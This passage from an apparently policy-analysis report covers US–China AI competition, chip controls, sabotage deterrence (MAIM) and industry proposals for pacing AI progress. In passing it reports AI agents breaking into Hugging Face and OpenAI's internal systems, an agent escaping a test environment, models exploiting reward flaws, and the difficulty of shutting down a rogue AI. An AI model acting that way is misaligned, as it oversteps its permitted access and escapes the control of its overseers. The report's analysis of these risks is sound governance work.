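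Developers learn methods from published research, former employees of other companies, and distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. American companies now try to detect and block distillation, and one of The Business Times' sources partly blames these efforts for the delay to GLM-5.5. Companies can hide a model's reasoning and watch for suspicious customers, but they can't withhold its answers because they sell them.

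The evidence on whether chip controls have worked is therefore mixed. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports a gap of only 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models, down from at least 17.5 percentage points in 2023. Differences in score are hard to convert into time, but these don't show the controls pushing China further behind. But nobody knows what Chinese developers would have built with unlimited chips. AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that the controls make compute about 60% more expensive for them. The controls have clearly limited China's compute and probably slowed its models by some months, but they haven't produced a large American lead.

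### Chinese chips

Huawei can't replace Nvidia soon. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Each Huawei chip is also much weaker, so the company's total output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese memory alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much memory as China made that year, it would reach 11%.

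Huawei partly makes up for its weaker chips by connecting more of them, and Chinese developers have started to train on domestic hardware. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. But SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using Huawei chips delayed DeepSeek's next model.

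### Open-weight models

Chip controls limit who can train a frontier model, but they do little about a model whose parameters are already public. Once Moonshot publishes a model, nobody can recall the copies or stop people from trying to remove its safeguards. The amount of hardware needed to run it also falls quickly. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of nine to 900 a year, depending on the level.

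The United States could forbid American companies to publish their strongest models, but it can't forbid Chinese companies to do so. It can only slow Chinese companies' training or persuade China's government that publication is dangerous for China too. Amodei thinks a model's strength matters more than whether it is published. He sees little difference between open and closed models up to a certain scale, but wouldn't want a very powerful model to reach China through theft or publication. He also expects many companies to stop publishing their models once they need to make a profit.

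Chip controls can delay the spread of a dangerous ability, which helps if people use that time to build defences, such as by fixing software flaws before a model that can exploit them becomes public.

### Controlling developers directly

A government can also regulate the companies within its borders. Amodei points out that a law could solve a problem between American companies that voluntary promises can't, because it would bind all of them.

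Under a licensing system, a developer would need permission to train or release a model above some level. The government would need a law, expert staff and a clear rule about which models need a licence. Training compute is an obvious measure because officials can check it before a model exists, but any fixed threshold goes out of date. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes a January 2025 rule that set the threshold for export licences on closed models at 10²⁶ operations. If methods improved fourfold a year, a developer could match such a model two years later with a sixteenth of the compute and need no licence. Tests of what a model can do would be a better guide, but developers can only run them once the model exists. Licensing also would not restrict foreign developers, and delays at home would reduce the country's lead.

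Model weights, the parameters of a trained model, need protection because a thief can copy in hours what took months to train. Good security would require vetted staff, strict limits on who can reach the files, and defences against hackers who work for foreign governments. These measures slow research, and they are harder to maintain at a company that serves millions of customers, because it has to keep copies of its model in many places. OpenAI couldn't keep even its own agents out of its internal systems in July 2026, so a determined foreign intelligence service might well get in too. The 2025 rule required a licence to export closed weights above the threshold, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it and formally removed it in November 2026.

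In a looser arrangement, governments partner with developers, offering contracts, security help and intelligence in return for access and influence. Such a partnership needs little new law, so it can start quickly. Its main weakness is a conflict of interest, because a government whose military depends on a company's models has a reason to overlook problems with them.

Nationalisation would give the government the most control, allowing it to merge the leading companies, end the race between them and decide when to stop. In the United States this would almost certainly need an act of Congress, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman couldn't seize steel mills without one. The government would also have to compensate the owners and keep researchers who might prefer to leave. The greatest drawback is that the people who control the army and the police would also control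 the most powerful AI.

### Do controls provoke the race?

Critics argue that controls, like American promises to win, make China race harder, and that each new restriction gives it another reason to build an industry that Washington can't restrict. Nvidia similarly argues that every chip it can't sell to China creates a customer for Huawei. Huawei expects its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026.

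China has also retaliated. On 29 September 2025 the United States announced a rule that tightened restrictions on the affiliates of blacklisted companies. Ten days later China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many high-tech products need. Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* reports that both sides suspended these measures after President Trump met Xi Jinping. According to SemiAnalysis, the American commerce secretary said the United States had to resume some Nvidia sales to restart the supply of rare earths. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that Beijing has since denounced the three chip bills.

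Supporters reply that China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022 and would favour Huawei whatever Nvidia sold. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, expects China to create artificial demand for domestic chips by keeping American ones out of critical infrastructure. It adds that the controls on manufacturing equipment prevent Huawei from meeting the demand it already has. China restricted the H20 just after Washington had allowed its sale, which supports this reply. The controls probably strengthened a policy that China already had.

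Amodei argues mainly that a longer lead reduces the pressure to rush. Like Aschenbrenner, he imagines the United States having a two-year lead, and says it could use six months of that to make its AI safe.

Chips alone are unlikely to provide that lead. If effective compute grows tenfold a year and both countries learn the same methods, a two-year lead requires 100 times as much compute as China has. The current ratio is about seven. A ratio of 100 is possible, because Huawei might produce only about 1% as much compute as Nvidia in 2028 if it relies on Chinese memory. But the United States and its allies would have to stop nearly all legal chip sales, smuggling and rentals to China for several years, and that policy is the most likely to convince China that its survival is threatened.

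Which of these arguments is stronger depends heavily on when superintelligence arrives. Amodei accepts that China will probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years, but expects the decisive period to come by 2030 at the latest. If he is right, a few extra months now are well worth facing a rival chip industry in the late 2030s. If superintelligence is 15 years away, the United States will have used its strongest means of influence too early, and China will no longer need American chips when the danger comes.

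## Could rivals deter each other by threatening sabotage?

A government that can't keep chips away from a rival could still sabotage the rival's AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) builds a national security plan around this possibility. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, which supplies training data. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Great powers would threaten to disable any rival project that looked like a bid for AI dominance, and the threat would discourage them all from making such a bid.

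### Why a state might attack

The argument applies whether or not the rival could control its superintelligence. A rival with control might invent weapons that overwhelmed every other country, while an uncontrolled AI would endanger everyone. Other states would see both outcomes as threats to their survival, and promises of peaceful use wouldn't reassure them, so they would try to stop the project before it succeeded.

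*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, describes the main warning sign as an "intelligence recursion", which is recursive self-improvement with no people involved, unlike today's AI-assisted research.

A state would begin by spying on a rival's project. It could then escalate to secretly interfering with a model's training, then to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, to bombing data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja think states could already do all of this, because frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, most laboratories have poor security, and the chip supply is fragile.

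Since states have both the motive and the means, MAIM is partly a prediction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also suggests that mutual threats of sabotage may be what happens by default. Hendrycks and his co-authors want to make that situation less dangerous in four ways:

- States would tell each other which projects would provoke which response.
- Developers would build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.
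- Inspections, perhaps with help from AI, would let states distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service.
- States would avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals took it as preparation for a bid for dominance.

The strategy combines MAIM with nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation means keeping advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, whom threats of sabotage wouldn't deter. Competitiveness means using AI to strengthen the country's economy and armed forces, for example by making more chips at home. These aims can conflict, since a country that makes its own chips is harder for a rival to cut off.

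### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name is a deliberate reference to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed itself. But the two work quite differently.

**Table 10. Nuclear deterrence and MAIM**

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What a state threatens to destroy | The attacker's cities | The rival's AI project |
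| When it would act | After a nuclear attack | Before the rival finishes its project |
| What it has to detect | Incoming missiles or explosions | Progress in research |
| How visible its action would be | Impossible to miss | Anything from undetectable to obvious |
| What its action would achieve | Punishment | Prevention |
| What the other side loses by holding back | Very little | Its chance of superintelligence |

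Whether a threat of sabotage works depends mostly on its timing. In Tan's model of a nuclear standoff, a state attacks only if the prize is worth more than (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*, where *π* is the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, *I* is what the state loses by attacking and *D* is what it loses if the enemy retaliates. If *I* is 10 and *D* is 200, the prize has to be worth more than 47 when *π* is 85%, but more than 1,900 when *π* is 10%. Weapons that can survive a first strike therefore deter an attack. Tan argues that nothing similar can deter a race to AGI, because the winner would be too powerful for anyone to punish. MAIM avoids this problem because the attack would come before the rival had an AGI to defend itself with.

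But this also requires states to be ready to strike first. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that peace held in the Cold War because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first official policy. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They say it has to work for only some years, until states can move to a more stable arrangement that they can verify. This is a good answer to people who reject MAIM merely because it isn't nuclear deterrence, but it doesn't show that a system of first strikes would be stable.

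The historical precedents aren't very reassuring either. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. The sabotage didn't stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons, and none of these cases involved two roughly equal powers threatening each other in peacetime.

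### Would the threat be enough?

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, had earlier objected to MAIM. They argued that a state that gives up its AI project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it might as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage.

Suppose a project costs *K*, success is worth *V*, and sabotage stops the project with probability *s*. Sabotage may also do further harm, *L*. Going ahead is worth (1 − *s*)*V* − *K* − *sL* on average, and holding back is worth nothing. The threat of sabotage therefore deters the project if *s* is above (*V* − *K*)/(*V* + *L*).

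**Table 11. How reliable sabotage has to be to deter a project that costs 10**

| Value of success | No further harm | Further harm of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 95% |

Some critics conclude that MAIM can't produce a stable equilibrium. They argue that if leaders expect almost unlimited wealth and power from superintelligence, no realistic threat will be reliable enough to deter them, so each state will pursue its own project and also want to attack the other's. Root's model, in which each country does better by sabotaging the other, gives some support to this worry.

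The objection is strongest if the prize is practically infinite, but an infinite prize would justify almost any gamble, and real leaders don't behave that way. They must also consider that they might lose control of the AI. If they thought there was an even chance of this, a prize of 100 would be worth at most 50 to them, and sabotage would have to be only 80% reliable to deter them. Still, the table shows that MAIM is weakest against the leaders it most needs to deter, who are those who expect the most from superintelligence.

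Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and might choose safer methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it continued anyway, others would know how hostile it was. This is plausible, but it describes a long contest of sabotage more than successful deterrence, and every attack would carry some risk of war. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would pursue dominance regardless of the consequences, but they have no direct evidence for this.

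In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford explains how MAIM could lead to restraint. This depends on American leaders believing that China would carry out its threats. They would then have to choose between risking strikes on US data centres and negotiating a slowdown for both countries. The slowdown would be better than a war, so MAIM could give the United States a reason to negotiate even if nobody attacked.

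The RAND critics don't find the threat credible because, they argue, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. The war with Iran in 2026 showed that individual data centres are vulnerable. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reports that Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain were still out of action in September, months after Iran hit them. In July Iran also claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

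But Iran wasn't trying to slow AI research. It wanted to cause economic pain, according to Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026). Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) reports that the American military also used Gulf data centres. Iran was already at war and had no nuclear weapons. The strikes therefore only partly answer the RAND critics' practical doubt, and they don't show that China or the United States would bomb the other's territory to stop a research project.

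### Can rivals see enough?

A state can't stop a bid for superintelligence that it doesn't notice, and it might attack a harmless project by mistake. Jason Ross Arnold makes this the centre of his criticism in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). He gives four reasons to expect mistakes:

- Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter more. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because it had needed much less hardware than they expected.
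- A breakthrough could happen faster than an intelligence service could confirm it.
- Many laboratories, some with several sites, are working on advanced AI.
- Spying can itself provoke a rival, particularly since a spy who can measure its progress can probably also steal its methods.

False alarms could be common even if intelligence services were good. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that a rival is secretly attempting a recursion. An intelligence service detects 90% of real attempts but raises a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. After an alarm, the chance that the attempt is real is 0.045/(0.045 + 0.095), or 32%, so about two out of three attacks would hit a project that wasn't a threat. Attacking would still look sensible to a leader who thought losing the race was more than about three times as bad as the consequences of an attack.

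The numbers are invented, but false intelligence is a real danger, and AI can add to it. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026) recounts a CNN report that an American military analyst used a language model to write an intelligence report in the spring of 2026. The intelligence report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to intercept the ship. The state of a secret research project is much harder to check than a ship's cargo.

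Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. The fear of being left behind would indeed exist anyway, but a government that has promised to attack has less freedom to wait for better information, so MAIM can make a false alarm more dangerous. Their stronger argument is that states threatened with sabotage would have a reason to accept inspections, which would reduce the number of mistakes if they started before a crisis. But inspections would also give a rival more information about what to attack, as Mueller points out in the collection by Kreps and colleagues.

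### Red lines and escalation

Nuclear deterrence has a fairly clear red line, because everyone can tell when someone uses a nuclear weapon. The RAND critics argue that there is no obvious moment in AI development to attack. They expect each side to watch the other with near-paranoia, and warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a fully automated research programme is a usable red line. Another critic, David Abecassis, objects that AI might get from there to superintelligence in days or weeks, too quickly for anyone to react. They reply that most forecasts are for months or years, and that states could choose an earlier line if necessary.

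They also argue that a deterrent threat doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threat by taking down the power grid. This example counters the claim that vague red lines can never work. But a blackout is public, so both sides would know it had happened, whereas they might disagree about whether a secret laboratory had stopped its research.

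Escalation is harder to deal with. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM works even if the victim can't tell who attacked it, since the training run is ruined either way. That is true of prevention, but they also want small attacks to warn a rival that worse will follow, and a warning is of little use if the rival doesn't know who sent it. The rival might not realise it had been attacked, because AI training often goes wrong without sabotage. It might also blame a foreign government for an accident. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators were able to trace the attack to a test that had gone wrong, but in a tense period, a company that found an intruder might suspect China first.

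Mueller adds that covert sabotage is cheap and risks few lives, so a state may try it even when it has little chance of success. Threatening to sabotage that state's project in return might not deter it, because a state losing the race would gladly sacrifice its own project to stop the leader's, as a chess player would give up a rook for a queen.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer MAIM to racing because it gives both sides a reason to slow down. But they worry that if developers became good at keeping out spies and hackers, missile strikes would be the only threat left, and states would have no milder way to show that they were serious.

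### Surviving the transition instead

RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a very different response to the danger that one state will attack another's AI projects. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, they argue that the United States should be able to withstand the transition to AGI, whoever leads it. The country would make its AI industry resilient enough that attacking it would achieve little, and would develop ways to counter adversaries' new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to avoid disaster and keep as many options open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

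Mueller's earlier chapter suggests what resilience could involve. Developers could keep spare capacity, including in allied countries, and make sure no single failure would stop their work. Governments could get better at tracing secret attacks. Most of these measures don't threaten anyone, so a rival has less reason to answer them with weapons of its own. But the country has to pay for them in advance, they can slow research, and private companies may refuse to bear the cost. An attacker can also choose whichever target remains unprotected.

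Rideout favours protecting a country's data centres, which conflicts with MAIM. Under MAIM, both sides need to remain vulnerable, because a state with a well-protected project might be able to finish it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, also favours protection. It calls the lack of a national AI deterrence strategy a significant gap in American policy, but the strategy it describes would deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging American AI, and so would discourage the attacks MAIM relies on.

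Mazarr's alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium", is close to Rideout. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, keep up with each other's progress, and prepare society for AI-assisted terrorism and accidents. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so neither country would face a single moment of defeat. Another RAND publication, from July 2026, argues that if serious AI incidents become common, the ability to cope with them could be a national advantage.

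But resilience doesn't stop anyone from building a superintelligence. If a rival gained a decisive advantage, or lost control of an AI that could kill everyone, spare data centres wouldn't save the United States. The choice between the strategies therefore depends largely on the speed of takeoff. If takeoff takes many years, a resilient country can adapt and has little need to threaten its rivals. If it takes days, there isn't time for either strategy to work. The case for MAIM is strongest in between, when rivals have time to notice a recursion and stop it but couldn't catch up if they let it continue.

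### What the events of 2026 imply

Destroying enough compute to matter would be a huge task because there is now so much of it, in so many places. China has about a seventh as much compute as the United States, so it would have to destroy about 86% of American compute to reach parity. The effect might not last long either. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, destroying 90% of a country's compute sets it back by only a year. It would recover sooner if its suppliers kept delivering chips.

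An attack on the chip supply would do more lasting damage, but the most important factories are in Taiwan. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race already makes a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

Stopping a particular AI system may be difficult even for the government of the country it runs in. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) finds that American authorities couldn't quickly and legally cut the power to such a system. They might not know where it was running, and in two recent cases backup power kept data centres going after they lost their connection to the grid. A foreign saboteur wouldn't need a court order but would face the same practical problems.

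Sabotage is less useful because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are nearly level. An attack that stopped one of them would leave the other two to carry on, probably with much more government support and better security.

They also weaken the motive for an attack. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* points out that reaching superintelligence a week before a rival wouldn't automatically bring supremacy, which depends on the gap in capabilities. If Chinese models stay nearly as good as American ones, China is unlikely to lose its place as a great power. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders may even be content to let the Americans reach AGI first and then copy them, in which case sabotage would destroy the research they hoped to use. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. As Table 3 shows, a three-month lead is worth far more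 if capability doubles every month instead of every year. China would therefore have a much stronger reason to attack if it believed that American research was about to become fully automatic.

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed therefore matters for MAIM. Anthropic hasn't crossed the red line that Hendrycks and Khoja propose, because people still choose the ideas and check the results. But AI is gradually taking over more of the work, and outsiders might not notice when it took over the rest. METR needed Anthropic's internal data to reach that conclusion. Chinese intelligence would have to make a harder judgement without the company's help, perhaps while the pace was still increasing. If the AI Futures Project is right that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, the two governments have about a year to agree on what would count as crossing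 the line and how each could check.

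## Can companies slow down without losing to rivals?

Companies could slow down before governments agree on anything. Several now say they want to, but each fears that the others would overtake it. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier developers, describes every company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "pacing", which means slowing but not halting the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

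### Earlier attempts

OpenAI's 2018 charter offered one way out of a race. If another careful project that shared OpenAI's values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. Typically, it would do this when the other project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough. If each developer thinks it is the safest, as in Tan's "saviour premium", none will find a rival that qualifies.

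None of the leading laboratories paused when the open letter of 2023 asked them to. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, and he thinks an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. His point is fair for alignment research, but a pause also gives people time to write laws and work out how to check compliance. Three years after the letter, according to the employees' statement, the world still lacks the tools to slow down together.

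Anthropic's approach was a "race to the top", in which a careful company makes its rivals more careful. Rivals can adopt the safety techniques it publishes, and they copy practices that help it attract staff. Its published risk analyses also help the public oversee the whole industry. Amodei stresses that a race to the top doesn't mean building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

Amodei acknowledges that while the leading company has the most influence over the others, "being ahead also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. He concedes that the strategy also works for a company that is behind, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic could pursue it without pushing the frontier forward.

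Another limit of the race to the top is that a company that copies a rival's slowdown loses ground to everyone who doesn't, whereas copying a popular safety practice sets it back little. Amodei calls for legislation as well as good examples in his recent essays, which suggests he sees this limit too.

### Amodei's plan

Two things persuaded Amodei in September 2026 that the industry had to slow down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His plan has three steps:

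1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of its own employees, so they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Banks sometimes have government supervisors who work alongside their staff in this way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

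*‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, had spoken against slowing down two days earlier. Agreeing required nothing of the three companies, since nobody had yet proposed a specific limit.

Amodei became more specific on 30 November, when he set out five principles for American legislation. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes much of the wording:

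- **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the risks each time it began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally. It would also have to disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models.
- **Embedded evaluators.** All frontier developers would have to admit them.
- **A speed limit.** A company would have to wait before it could use a much more capable model to improve future ones. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it.
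- **Pacing the frontier.** The government could block models that reached certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security.

The speed limit targets recursive self-improvement directly. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Suppose researchers always have to work with a model two months older than their company's newest one. If capability doubles every six months, the older model is about 80% as capable as the newest. If it doubles every month, the older model is only a quarter as capable. The wait slows research only a little at today's pace, but much more if progress accelerates.

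A company could try to avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps, none of which made a model "significantly" more capable. The agency would have to compare each new model with one from several months earlier as well as with the one before it.

### What Anthropic did by itself

Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that six weeks is "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

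Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, used the group's model of AI progress to estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The estimate is low because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, and the company can use what it has learned when pretraining starts in January.

Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things. Anthropic can lose customers by releasing a model six weeks late even if its research hardly slows down. The delay may therefore be a real commercial sacrifice that gives the world very little extra time, though it could still be useful if Anthropic's security is much better by January.

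Anthropic will also try a 14-day version of the speed limit. After it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait two weeks before using that model for research into making future models more capable. Lifland estimates the effect of such waits on two milestones, assuming the waits continue throughout the takeoff. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) applies the AI Futures Project's model to a third milestone, superintelligence.

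**Table 12. Estimated delay from waiting periods**

| Milestone | 14-day wait | 60- to 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI that fully automates AI research | 2 weeks | about 2 months |
| AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

All these figures come from one group's model, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation, and Lifland warns that his are highly uncertain. Even though they are based on the generous assumption that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, none comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. Gould and Bostock explain that researchers would keep using the best model they were already allowed to use, which would be only slightly behind.

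The statistician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car travelling at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Anthropic offering to slow down to 85. Lifland sees the 14-day wait more favourably. He calls it "non-negligible" and thinks it is good practice for longer ones, though he would prefer to pause AI research altogether.

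Investors don't seem to have minded. Parekh relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news. This is some reason to doubt that investors will always punish a company for modest restraint, though the evidence is weak because share prices move for many reasons.

### Can outsiders tell?

A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might just have finished pretraining several models and already planned to spend the next few weeks on later stages of training. Another reader replied that if the company were faking a pause, an employee would probably expose it. Rivals deciding whether to slow down would want better assurance than the likelihood of a leak.

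Embedded evaluators could provide it, because they could see what the company's chips were doing. Anthropic has begun to admit them, starting with staff from METR. But evaluators can't necessarily tell the public everything they learn. Anthropic had the right to redact anything in METR's study that wasn't already public, and it did redact some material. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the study's findings depended on them.

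This arrangement avoids the information hazard of the 2013 model, because an evaluator can confirm that a company is keeping a promise without revealing how capable its models are. But everyone else has to trust the evaluator.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well they oversee AI agents' actions, and how they divide their compute. The compute figures would be the most useful for checking a slowdown. If a company said it had moved half its effort to safety but its evaluators found that 90% of its compute still went to making models more capable, the claim would be hard to defend.

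### OpenAI's proposal

On the day Amodei published his five principles, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a different kind of limit. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, want developers to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improved, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious companies aren't left behind. OpenAI says that in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, it paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost".

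Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on the idea, but it fairly describes what OpenAI has committed to so far.

OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Suppose it gives the correct tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, the same as if it had given each correct token a probability of 1/4. Its perplexity is 4, meaning that on average it is as uncertain as if there were four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each correct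 token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity instead and call it the loss. It is 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

OpenAI's chief scientist argues for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Benchmarks test particular skills, but he thinks most of the surprising new abilities come from better prediction. He expects further "transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, although he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree not to cross a first limit until they have better ways to monitor AI, such as a successor to reading the reasoning a model writes as it works.

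In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that comparing companies takes some care because Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word. Suppose two models give the correct word a probability of 1/16. If the first treats the word as one token, its perplexity is 16. If the second splits it into four tokens with a probability of 1/2 each, its perplexity is 2, though it is no better at predicting the word. OpenAI's staff replied that this is easy to correct, for example by measuring the loss per word on a shared set of texts.

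### What perplexity misses

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), responded by publishing his company's loss figures. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees problems with using it as a limit, mainly because it covers only pretraining and not reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and carry out tasks.

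OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of general capability and o3 scored 149, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. Sina Finance gives another of Kaplan's examples, GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against about 0.90) but a capability score of only 137. A rule against losses below 0.88 would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

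Kaplan also expects that a limit on pretraining would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems because models can learn to exploit flaws in the reward. Companies could also use the time to find better training methods to use once the limit rose.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) calls this stock of unused methods an overhang. A thief could steal the methods, or a company could break the agreement and use them to catch up very quickly. The paper also shows how easily a company could cheat. For example, a model that never produces the letter Z gives some correct words a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, however capable it is. An auditor would notice this but might miss subtler ways of cheating.

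Larsen and colleagues still think the limit would help, as long as a reasonable third party enforced it. They argue that even a flawed standard gives companies more time, and that companies could improve it later. But they would rather cap the compute that companies use for AI research. This would also slow the search for new methods, though it would leave companies with spare chips that they could switch back to research if the cap ended.

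A perplexity limit therefore looks weak by itself but useful as one of several measures. OpenAI's proposal allows for this, since Pachocki refers to "perplexity and other measurements". The two chief scientists have at least published figures that companies normally keep secret, and Pachocki did so knowing they would help his competitors.

### The White House Accord

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control in the accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026:

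1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

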